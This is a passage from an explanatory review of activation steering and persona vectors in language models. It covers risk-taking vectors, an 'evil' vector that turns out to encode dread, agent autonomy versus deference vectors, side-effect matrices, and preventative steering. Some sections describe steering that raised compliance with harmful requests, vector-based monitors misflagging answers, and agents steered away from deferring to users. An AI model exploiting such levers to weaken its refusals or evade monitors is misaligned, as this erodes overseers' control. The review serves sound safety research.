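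The 32% figure depends on how we average. Suppose removal cuts one vector's effect from 10 to 1 and another's from 2 to 1. The average of the two retentions is 30%, but the total effect falls from 12 to 2, a retention of 17%. Kocielnik and colleagues' figure gives more weight to precise measurements. Dividing the average effect after removal by the average effect before it gives 14% instead. Either way, the remaining behavioral effect didn't pass the threshold at any dose.

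Removing about 5% of a task-instruction vector's length eliminated 59% of its effect. The vectors before and after such an edit have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so even very similar vectors can have very different effects.

The quantity cue may be a legitimate part of the instruction rather than a confound, because players in the card task take more risk by turning over more cards. The original vector works if we only want more cards turned over. The cue becomes a problem when we expect the vector to encourage risk in situations where the riskier option isn't a larger number.

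Neither task can distinguish a vector for risk from a vector for large numbers, because a larger number is the riskier answer in both. A version of the card task could have the model choose how many cards to leave face down. A vector for risk should then lower the answer, while a vector for large numbers should raise it.

The 74% for own choices also needs careful interpretation, because these vectors compare rounds with different numbers of loss cards and different stakes. If the model turns over more cards when the odds are good, the vector could represent good odds rather than willingness to accept bad ones. None of the twelve surface directions represents the odds, so the removal test couldn't detect this.

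### Other explanations for the gap

The study covers one trait, and risk-taking may be an unusually hard one. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioral tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. If the two tasks don't measure the same disposition in people, a risk-taking vector might not affect a model's behavior on both.

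The study is also a limited test of persona vectors. Only one of the five trait-description recipes resembles the persona-vector method, and it is a simplified version. It accounts for eight of the 40 behavioral combinations, and the researchers left it out of the test with higher doses.

Where the researchers read the activations could also matter. They read them over neutral text for most trait descriptions, but just before the model made a decision for task instructions and the model's own choices. Reading position can't be the full explanation, because task-instruction vectors lost most of their behavioral effect once the surface cues were gone, even though the position stayed the same. Prompting also produced a similar ranking of the recipes, and it involves no reading position.

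Answer probabilities may also differ from what a model would write. The models assigned about 98% of their probability to valid numbers on the card task but only 4% on the balloon task, because they rarely began their balloon answers with a bare number. The balloon scores therefore cover a small part of what the models were likely to say.

Both tasks involve single decisions, so the results may not apply to longer work. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that steering an agent for autonomy changed its tool use, but steering for risk calibration failed.

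### When trait descriptions do affect choices

Larger models may connect traits to behavior more reliably. In Han and colleagues' study, 82% of the links between traits and tasks in Qwen3-235B ran in the same direction as in humans. It was the only model that did clearly better than chance. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) prompted GPT-4o with Big Five descriptions and asked how much guaranteed money it would accept instead of a gamble. Higher openness went with more risk-taking over gains (correlation 0.63), although no prompt made the model risk-seeking in absolute terms. In the older GPT-4-Turbo, higher openness went with less risk-taking.

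Those experiments used prompts, so they don't establish that a vector would work. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) tested both prompts and vectors in Llama-3.3-70B. The model chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. Steering with sparse autoencoder features or probe directions changed its choices. But the researchers trained the probes on examples of risk-taking behavior, which provide more information than a description of a risk-taker.

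A direction built from a smaller model's choices can also work better than one built from words. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B choose between gambles 3,000 times. They used these choices to estimate the model's preference for each gamble, then found a direction in its activations that predicted those estimates. Adding the direction made the model more likely to take gambles from a different set, while a vector built from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect.

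The choice-based vector also changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, such as bungee jumping. This transfer looks broader than the 7% in Kocielnik and colleagues' study, though the two results aren't directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues steered at whichever layer worked best for each task, which was layer 39 for the gambles and layer 8 for the ratings. Rating how dangerous an activity is also differs from saying how likely you would be to do it.

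The clearest counterexample is a persona vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the risk study. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) started with a written description of answers that benefit others, often to the speaker's disadvantage. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a dose of 3. But strong negative doses also increased the gifts, so some of the change at high doses may be a general disturbance. Comparing the results with those from random directions would help show how much.

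The contrastive data may explain why altruism worked better than risk. Sun and Zhang built their vector from 50 moral dilemmas on topics like charitable giving, which closely resemble the Dictator Game. Kocielnik and colleagues asked about parties, holidays and deadlines, so their persona vector came from answers that rarely involved a gamble. A vector meant to affect decisions should probably be built from questions that include decisions. Mentioning decisions in the description doesn't seem to be enough, because one of the risk-disposition recipes described betting and speculative investments but still didn't change behavior at the standard dose.

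Steering can affect a model's language and choices differently, even when the vector comes from a description of how to treat others. Sun and Zhang derived a forgiveness vector from a description that included giving second chances and restoring trust. In a game where the other player had already betrayed the model, steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's forgiveness ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving. Under strong steering, the model often sent only about $30 of a possible $100, explaining that a small amount was a careful way to rebuild confidence.

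A direction's effect on self-description can also depend on the system prompt. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), an extraversion vector changed which statements a model chose to describe itself, but the effect disappeared when the system prompt already described a character. A vector that changes questionnaire answers without such a prompt may therefore fail to change even the self-descriptions of a model deployed with one.

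## Can the direction implement a different concept from the one it is named after?

A vector can strongly affect behavior and still have the wrong name. Researchers name a vector after the description they started from, and the judge scores only the trait in that description. If a "caution" vector makes a model anxious, and anxious answers score well for caution, the test won't show that the vector implements a different concept.

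A vector named for caution could instead produce a neighboring concept, such as anxiety, or a broader disposition, such as passivity, which makes a model decline gambles along with everything else. It could also make the model sound exaggeratedly nervous while it chooses as boldly as before. Adding anxious answers to the contrastive data might fix the first problem, but detecting passivity requires tests of other behaviors, and detecting a change only in how the model talks requires tests of its choices.

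### Dread under the name of evil

An experiment posted online in 2026 looked for persona vectors that implement a different concept from the one they are named after, by having a model describe its own vectors. The experimenters used the original method to build vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B. With the evil vector added, the model's answers averaged 92.89 out of 100 for evil. But when asked to describe itself, the steered model gave somewhat incoherent replies, so the experimenters taught the unsteered model a new word for the behavior.

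The technique comes from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), and it has four steps:

1. Add a made-up word to the model's vocabulary. The word consists of an embedding, which is the vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer. Its starting values come from an unrelated existing word.
2. Collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one with the behavior and one without it.
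3. Put the new word in the prompt, as in "Give me a ~word answer", and adjust the embedding until the model favors the answers with the behavior. Everything else in the model stays fixed.
4. Ask the model what the word means.

The experimenters trained one word on the prompted answers used to build the evil vector and another on answers the model wrote while steered. The word from the prompted answers meant roughly what they expected. The model described the word from the steered answers many times, and a judge condensed the descriptions into a single instruction, which amounted to masochistic existential dread with only a little evil. Answers written with this word still scored 80.21 for evil and lay further along the evil vector than the steered answers did.

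To check the description, the experimenters prompted for answers that were "dreadful but not evil". When asked how to become powerful, the model called the pursuit of power "a grim mirage". These gloomy answers scored only 18.71 for evil, but they lay about as far along the evil vector as the steered answers, so a monitor using this vector would have wrongly flagged them as evil.

The model described the sycophancy word mainly as warmth. Answers that were "warm but not sycophantic" also lay far along the sycophancy vector, although they scored 55.37 for sycophancy, compared with 89.13 under steering. The result for hallucination is less clear. The model described the hallucination word as mysticism, and mystical answers lay far along the vector, but their hallucination score didn't fall much. The mystical persona tended to correct a false claim and then play along with it, for example by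 acknowledging that JFK never met aliens and then imagining that he had. The judge counted this as hallucination, which is debatable.

### Is it dread or a mixture?

The experimenters conclude that the evil vector is better explained as a dread vector that brings evil with it. Their evidence that dread is mixed into the vector is stronger than their evidence that dread has replaced evil. Suppose the vector contains 3 units of evil and 4 of dread, and the two directions are perpendicular. Its dot product is 20 with an answer that has 5 units of dread and no evil, and 15 with an answer that has 5 units of evil and no dread. A vector with 4 units of dread and no evil would give 20 and 0. Both vectors give high readings for dreadful answers, so we also need readings for answers that are evil but not dreadful to tell them apart.

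The experimenters also ran this comparison, and the "evil but not dreadful" answers stood out only slightly less, which looks more like the mixture. This is the fairest comparison available, because each of these sets came from a single detailed prompt. The original evil answers came from five vaguer prompts, so the experimenters caution that readings for those answers aren't directly comparable with readings for the dreadful ones.

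The prompt told the model not to be evil, so the low score of 18.71 mostly shows that the model obeyed. To learn whether answers full of dread also tend to be evil, we would have to ask for them without forbidding evil and then score them for evil.

Hewitt and colleagues call this kind of check plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the model's description of it and measure how much of the behavior the description reproduces. In Gemma-3-4B, new words for seven simple concepts reproduced on average 92% of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training answers. Long descriptions reproduced 83%, and the best one-word synonyms only 39%. A fluent description can still leave out most of a word's effect, as with a word that made the model use "like" more often, where the description reproduced 32% of the difference and the word itself 103%.

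A description can also produce the intended behavior even when its usual English meaning is different. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, "lack" captured the new word's terse tone better than "single-sentence" did. "Dread" could be similarly misleading, although the gloomy answers and their high readings make this less likely.

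The source of the dread is also unclear. The vector and the first word came from the same prompted answers, but only the word trained on steered answers came to mean dread. Steering may have added some of the dread, perhaps because of the strength used. The general pattern held across random seeds and steering strengths, but only in this one model.

### Objections to the experiment

One commenter doubted that new words can be trained to give faithful descriptions, and worried that measuring texts along one vector reduces a complicated difference between them to a single number. The commenter thought it safer to conclude that steering vectors contain a lot of meaning beyond the intended concept.

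Another commenter blamed the examples. They argued that someone who talked like the evil answers would seem dramatic rather than evil, because people who do evil mostly talk like everyone else. If so, the vector may represent its examples quite well, and the meaning changed earlier, when a model turned the description into dramatic answers.

The sycophancy result also has more than one interpretation. When the experimenters asked for synonyms instead of a description, the model offered "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels", which suggest infatuation more than ordinary warmth. A third commenter replied that sycophancy in language models had always been close to warmth, and that calling it sycophancy was the mistake. The commenter cited as evidence Anthropic's finding that strengthening a "loving" vector makes Claude more sycophantic.

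*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 causally influence several behaviors, including sycophancy. It also reports that activity along the "loving" vector, measured just before the model replied, rose for all eight messages tested, including a complaint that the model's last answer was useless.

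If warmth is one cause of sycophancy, some warmth belongs in a sycophancy vector. But if the specified behavior is only less flattery and less false agreement, that warmth is contamination, because subtracting the vector could also make the model colder. The vector might also miss other causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes that sycophancy can arise from warmth, approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Conflict avoidance would appear as hedged, cautious deference, which a vector for warmth could easily fail to reduce.

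### One disposition under five names

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* may show a broad disposition replacing several narrower traits. Jia Qing Yap built steering vectors for an agent's autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on sparse autoencoder features to separate examples with high and low levels of the trait, then used the autoencoder's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a steering vector.

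The model worked through 50 tasks under 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. It could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap measured each trait by counting actions:

- **Autonomy:** whether the model never asked the user for help.
- **Tool use:** the number of tool calls other than requests for help.
- **Persistence:** the number of turns.
- **Risk:** the share of calls that ran code or wrote files.
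- **Deference:** whether the model asked the user at least once.

Each column of the table shows one vector's effects on all five measures at a dose of 2. The effects are in Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the standard deviation. The last row shows the size of the vector's effect on its own trait divided by the size of its largest effect on another trait.

| Measure | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk-calibration vector | Deference vector |
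|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |
| Ratio | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

No vector affected its own trait more than every other trait. For persistence the ratio is 0.52/1.29 = 0.40, and for risk calibration it is 0.40/1.29 = 0.31. The ratios ignore sign, which makes two vectors look better than they were. The persistence vector made the model less persistent, and the deference vector made it less deferential. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly control the same disposition, whether to act independently or defer to the user.

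Part of this overlap comes from how the traits were measured. A run counts as deferential exactly when it doesn't count as autonomous, so any effect on one measure is an equal and opposite effect on the other, and the ratio for the autonomy and deference vectors couldn't have exceeded 1. But both vectors affected tool use more than their own traits, so their ratios would have been below 1 even without the mirrored measure.

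A bigger problem is that a run with no tool calls also counts as autonomous. Without steering, 38% of runs made no tool calls. Yap reports 70% with the risk-calibration vector, so some of its apparent autonomy may have been inactivity. Yap also didn't test random directions, and some of the doses were very large. At a dose of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of an activation, and any disturbance that large might stop a model from asking for help.

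The vectors still had different effects, even if those effects weren't the traits the vectors were named after. With the autonomy vector at a dose of 2, 48% of tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. With the tool-use vector at a dose of 3, 88% of tool calls were web searches.

#### Different directions, similar behavior

The highest cosine similarity between any two of the five vectors was 0.086. Most pairs came from different layers, where the comparison means little, but the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors came from the same layer and had a similarity of −0.065. Nearly perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects. If a model's tendency to ask for help depends on the sum of two numbers in its activations, lowering either number by the same amount reduces that tendency equally. These two changes are perpendicular, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that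 two vectors implement separate traits.

Probe accuracy wasn't enough either. The risk-calibration probe explained 79.5% of the variation in its labels (R² = 0.795), almost the same as the tool-use probe (0.792). Yet only the tool-use vector clearly increased the model's tool use. Yap classifies risk calibration as a failure based on the number of tool calls, which isn't a measure of risk. The risk measure rose by 0.40, but the increase wasn't statistically significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests.

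### A few dimensions shared by hundreds of traits

Vectors for personality traits in ordinary conversation also have a lot in common. *The Assistant Axis* analyzes 240 trait vectors in three models using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Four dimensions explained 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven did in Llama 3.3 70B. If the 240 vectors had been perpendicular and equally long, explaining 70% would have taken about 168 dimensions.

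The main dimension ran roughly from calm, methodical and conscientious to impulsive, edgy and flippant. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from analytical to intuitive and the third from accessible to erudite. Suppose the vectors for "cautious" and "patient" each consist of 0.8 units of shared calmness and 0.6 units of something specific to the trait. Their cosine similarity would be 0.8² = 0.64, and steering with either one would add more calmness than caution or patience.

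The overlap may reflect how people think about personality. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 385 traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the model from the dread experiment. Two dimensions, which they interpret as competence and warmth, explained 59% of the variation. The relations among the vectors correlated at 0.77 with those in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, and still at 0.71 after they excluded comparisons between near-synonyms.

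The prompts included character names as well as traits, which could have introduced some of this structure. But on a matched set of traits, the correlation was still 0.64 without the names, compared with 0.78 with them. The model seems to have learned which traits people expect to find together. If people expect kind characters to be cheerful, a kindness vector may add cheerfulness even when the description doesn't mention it. Geng and colleagues didn't test whether steering has this effect.

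Other results suggest that a vector can overlap with another trait's vector and still mainly change the intended trait. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.60, but steering with "nervous" still changed nervousness more than carelessness. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports average similarities of only 0.08 to 0.09 between Big Five vectors in two models. However, strong positive and negative similarities can cancel out in an average, and the neuroticism vector did point partly away from the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors.

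### A performance of the trait

Trait vectors can also measure how someone talks instead of what they are like. Geng and colleagues used their vectors to score the personalities of 256 fictional characters from their dialogue. The scores mostly agreed with human ratings, but they were wrong for characters whose speech is misleading. For example, Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined, but people had rated him as spontaneous.

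A vector that detects a manner of speaking may also produce one. One steered output from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a story about a man who longs to "wreak havoc on the entire world", scored 90.1 for evil. The opening they supplied already read like fiction, so a villain was a natural continuation. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-27B refused to play a sadistic character until steering was added, then began its answer with a stage direction about a slow exhale and a quiet chuckle. The theatrical style could have come from either the role-play prompt or the vector.

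Another source may be a push away from the model's default assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* reports that models steered strongly away from this persona often adopted a mystical, theatrical voice. For example, a steered Gemma playing a judge replied "I am the gavel" when asked who it was. The evil and hallucination vectors both come from subtracting ordinary assistant answers, so both may include this push. That could explain why the model described one as existential dread and the other as mysticism. Removing the assistant direction from both vectors and training new words for them would test this.

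Some of the components involved in personas seem to affect style in particular. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) examined six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. In each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three attention heads in a single layer contributed strongly to all six personas, and the researchers call these Style Modulation Heads. When they silenced the leading heads in Qwen, starting with these three, a prompted persona faded quickly, while scores for coherence and general knowledge stayed steady. Silencing random heads did not have this effect on the persona.

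Steering only the three heads usually gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence. With coherence kept at 80 or above, the average score for humor in Qwen was 60.7, compared with 17.8 for ordinary steering. The exceptions were evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama, where steering the whole residual stream just after attention worked better. Amplifying harmful traits through the heads sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction-following more than steering elsewhere did. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses aren't just a matter of style.

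The name "style" goes somewhat beyond the evidence even for the three heads. A knowledge test can show that a model doesn't need the heads to recall facts, but removing a real disposition to cause harm could also leave the test score unchanged. A more informative experiment would silence the heads in a model prompted to be evil and have it choose between a harmful action and a harmless one. If the model stopped talking like a villain but still chose the harmful action, the heads would control only style.

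## Which other behaviors change along with the intended one?

Testing only the intended trait can't show what else a vector changed. Yap found a shared disposition in the agent study only by counting five behaviors in every run. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviors, from empathy and humor to writing unit tests and refusing borderline requests.

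They used three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for the behavior and one suppressing it. A vector counted as working only if it moved the judge's score for its own behavior in the right direction. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model passed. Behaviors without a working vector stayed in the study as possible side effects of the working vectors.

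### How to measure one side effect

The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. To find out how steering for minimal answers affects the use of examples, the researchers took these steps:

1. Find the widest range of doses, from negative to positive, at which the text doesn't degenerate.
2. Choose five evenly spaced doses in that range and have the model answer each of 96 prompts four times at each dose. The prompts include vague requests, broken code and angry complaints, because a behavior such as calming someone down can't appear unless something calls for it.
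3. Have a judge score every answer from 1 to 4 for its use of examples.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the dose rises. The matrix entry, M, is the average of the 96 slopes.

Each vector has its own range of doses, so the researchers multiply the average slope by the width of that range, w, to get the total change in score:

Δ = wM

In a hypothetical case, the doses run from −0.04 to 0.04 and the score for examples falls steadily from 2.4 to 2.0. The slope is −5 and the width is 0.08, so the change is −0.4. If half the prompts respond like this and the other half don't respond at all, Δ is −0.2.

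Each model generated about 128,000 answers, 20 for each combination of 67 steered behaviors and 96 prompts, and the judge scored every answer for all 67 behaviors. Steering one behavior caused a statistically significant change in 22 to 33 of the other 66 on average (33% to 50%), depending on the model.

The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. This is the change in score from the most negative dose to the most positive, so steering in only one direction should produce roughly half of it. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points over the full dose range.

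Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose. This suggests that the side effects come from what the vectors contain rather than from disturbing the model in general, although the check covered only six entries of the matrix.

It is less certain that every column measures the behavior it is named for. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first. But when one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ratings and the judge's met the study's standard for agreement on only four of 15 behaviors. Initiative and the use of examples, which appear in many of the largest effects, were not among the four.

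### From terse to elaborate

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. Vectors at one end of this pattern made answers more elaborate, with more examples, background and unrequested suggestions, while those at the other end made answers terse and punchy.

The pattern remained just as dominant when Ong and colleagues removed the judge's usual response to length from the scores. This suggests that it didn't arise simply because the judge gave longer answers higher scores on many rubrics, although the vectors that lengthened answers most did lie furthest along the pattern. The strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explained only 9–10% of the variance, so the rubrics don't all measure the same thing either.

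The contrastive prompts are a plausible source. Showing almost any helpful behavior requires a model to add something to its response, so prompts that elicit the behavior also call for more text than prompts that suppress it. The difference in means would then include length as well as the behavior, as it did for the invented caution vector.

Checking for more elaborate answers would reveal much of the total change but could miss the changes that matter most. About half of the individual side effects came mainly from something other than elaboration. In the two Gemma models, these included most of the effects on safety behaviors such as refusal. In Qwen, the safety effects were more closely tied to elaboration.

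### Effects that run one way

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each behavior significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Nearly all of these sign differences replicated when the researchers retested them on separate halves of the prompts.

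Engineers often check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two vectors. This can't predict a reversal, because the similarity is the same in either order:

cos(v_A, v_B) = cos(v_B, v_A)

The cosine similarity between two directions is the same in either order. If steering toward behavior A raises B by 0.3 and steering toward B lowers A by 0.3, any prediction based only on cosine similarity must get at least one of the signs wrong or predict no effect. For behaviors left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

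Reversals are only part of the reason cosine similarity predicts these effects poorly. By a rough calculation from the matrix, a perfect symmetric measure could have captured around 60% of total squared effects, so cosine similarity also misses much of what the two directions have in common. In one case that matters for safety, vectors more similar to the refusal vector did not tend to increase refusal more, so a low similarity doesn't establish that a vector will leave refusal unchanged.

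### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues' alternative treats the steered and the measured behavior differently. It needs one to two thousand ordinary answers from the unsteered model, with the judge's scores for all 67 behaviors:

1. Record the activations at the layer where steering would happen and at a layer four or five higher.
2. For each behavior, train a linear probe, r, to predict the judge's score from the higher activation.
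3. Fit a matrix, W, that predicts the higher activation from the lower one.
4. Forecast the effect of vector v_A on behavior B as (Wv_A) · r_B.

The matrix W estimates what the added vector will become at the higher layer, and the probe estimates how much the result will look like behavior B. Swapping A and B changes both the vector and the probe, so the predicted effect of A on B and the predicted effect of B on A can have opposite signs.

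Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for detail and one for hedging, and W leaves vectors unchanged. The thoroughness vector is (1, 0.5), and its probe reads the first number. The uncertainty vector is (−0.4, 1), and its probe reads the second. In this example, steering for thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.5, while steering for uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.4. The cosine similarity is 0.08 in either order.

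The researchers tested the method on behaviors whose measured side effects it hadn't used, and flagged the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts. The method predicted the sign of the side effect correctly in 68–78% of these cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ordinary cosine similarity got 66–75% right on the cases it flagged, and the difference between the two methods was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

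The forecast does better at ranking all of a vector's side effects, from strongest suppression to strongest amplification. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast can also be used for behaviors without a working steering vector, because it needs only a probe for the behavior being measured.

Neither method replaces measurement. The flagged cases included only 18–23% of the largest side effects, so an engineer who tested only those cases would miss most of them. Behaviors that most vectors affect strongly were also easier to identify from past measurements than from the forecast. The method is better suited to adding tests than to removing them.

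### The same target with different side effects

Side effects also depend on how someone builds and applies the vector. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured everything else on a benchmark covering nine areas of safety. They summarized the side effects as

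entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring the differences makes an improvement count as much as a decline. Entanglement therefore measures how much a model changed, and we have to look at the individual scores to see whether it got worse.

Two methods each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly half on a test of extrinsic hallucination, which means making claims with no support in the prompt or the training data. One method used the main direction of variation among contrasting examples, and the other used a difference in means from multiple-choice questions. The first method also reduced intrinsic hallucination, which means contradicting a text the user has supplied, but the second increased it. Because the first method improved both, the increase evidently came from the second method rather than from the goal of reducing extrinsic hallucination.

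Reasoning scores hardly changed under any method, while social behaviors such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable to side effects. A project that tests only reasoning after steering could therefore miss them. Some side effects had no obvious connection to the target behavior. For example, steering against hallucination moved political views as much as 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another.

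Siu and colleagues also tried a gate that applies the vector only to prompts resembling those it was meant for. For refusal, the gated vector was as strong as unrestricted steering and caused much less entanglement. For bias, the gate worked poorly because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary prompts that it often applied the vector when it shouldn't have.

### Does prompting have fewer side effects?

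Prompting changes other behaviors too, so a fair comparison with steering has to count the side effects of both. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 AxBench-style concepts. They tracked 11 possible side effects, including losses in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests. They expressed each loss as a share of the measure's range and averaged the 11 shares.

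Every activation-steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. Some methods had beaten prompting on AxBench's own score, which includes far fewer side effects. One of them, A-PSR, learns a vector and adjusts its strength for each token. In the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but scores on the 11 measures fell by an average of 12% of each measure's range.

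Weighting the 11 measures equally is arbitrary, so the researchers also tried a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them for both models. When the weightings put most of the weight on a few measures, it remained unbeaten in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

The researchers also gave Gemma-2-2B prompts in English and in four other languages. The table shows changes on scales from 0 to 2:

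| Method | Concept gain: English / other | Relevance loss: English / other | Fluency loss: English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference-in-means direction expressed the concept equally well in the other languages, but its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. Retesting only the intended effect would not have revealed this change.

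Some loss of relevance is unavoidable. The instructions behind the prompting baseline were to mention the concept even where it seemed out of place, and an answer about tax law that has to mention fishing will go off topic whatever method we use to produce it. Expressing a personality trait need not make an answer less relevant, so the ranking may not apply to personality traits.

### Steering during finetuning

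Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors preventatively. Engineers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they finetune a model on data that shows the trait, then remove it before the model is deployed. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights change less to produce it. Earlier researchers favored this approach because it preserved scores on a test of general knowledge.

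Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserved safety. They finetuned three models on data showing hallucination or sycophancy, with and without the matching vector. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, that each model went along with afterward:

| Model | Hallucination data: no vector | Hallucination data: highest dose | Sycophancy data: no vector | Sycophancy data: highest dose |
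|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 48 | 48 |

The hallucination vector made all three models much safer but was less effective at reducing hallucination. Even at the highest dose, 70% to 95% of the hallucination remained on the judge's scale. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so the usual checks would not have detected the effect on safety.

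Finetuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, and the vector may have mostly prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues didn't add a random vector during finetuning for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the protection depends on this particular direction.

Sycophancy is the exception to these favorable results. In Llama, the sycophancy vector raised compliance on HarmBench but lowered it on XSTest, another safety test. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59% while the HarmBench result stayed the same, although Tang and colleagues describe the sycophancy shifts as small. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

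Other vectors have clearly harmful side effects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that vectors from models finetuned on one narrow kind of bad data could cause harmful answers in unrelated areas, although those vectors didn't start from a trait description.

### When does a side effect belong to the trait?

A concise answer must explain less. If the description asks for concision, explaining less is part of the trait, and a vector that didn't reduce explanation would have failed to produce the trait. Counting the reduction as contamination would underrate a faithful vector.

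One way to tell whether a description entails a change is to ask whether any answer could satisfy the description without it. No three-sentence answer can contain five worked examples, so concision entails fewer examples. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that concise agents also seem less expert. A specialist can give a short answer that sounds expert, so the description doesn't entail this change, even if brevity leaves less room to show knowledge.

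Entailment can also explain only part of an effect. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for adding security defenses to code raised initiative by 0.92 points. The security rubric includes adding defenses the user didn't request, which is a form of initiative. But only 16 of the 96 prompts came from the coding set. Even if steering moved all 16 from the lowest score to the highest, they would account for only about two-thirds of the effect. The rest must come from the other sets, where the description gives much less reason to expect more initiative.

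Nobody has sorted the whole matrix this way. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between the texts of two rubrics barely predicted side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.07 to 0.10. Pairs of behaviors that almost never occurred together in ordinary answers were also no more common among the side effects than among all pairs. These results make it unlikely that definitions explain most of the matrix, but they don't rule it out, because similar wording is a poor guide to entailment. For example, "gives long answers" and "gives short answers" are nearly identical as text but have opposite meanings.

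#### Comparing with a prompted model

A second check is to prompt the same model for the trait and see whether the same change appears. The comparison is fair only if both methods produce the trait equally strongly:

excess side effect = change under steering − change under prompting

Suppose steering and prompting both raise concision by one point. Prompting also lowers the use of examples by 0.6 points but doesn't change politeness, while steering lowers the use of examples by 0.9 and politeness by 0.4. The extra drop from steering is 0.3 points for examples and 0.4 for politeness. Steering with a random direction at the same strength would help show how much of this extra drop is general damage from perturbing the activations.

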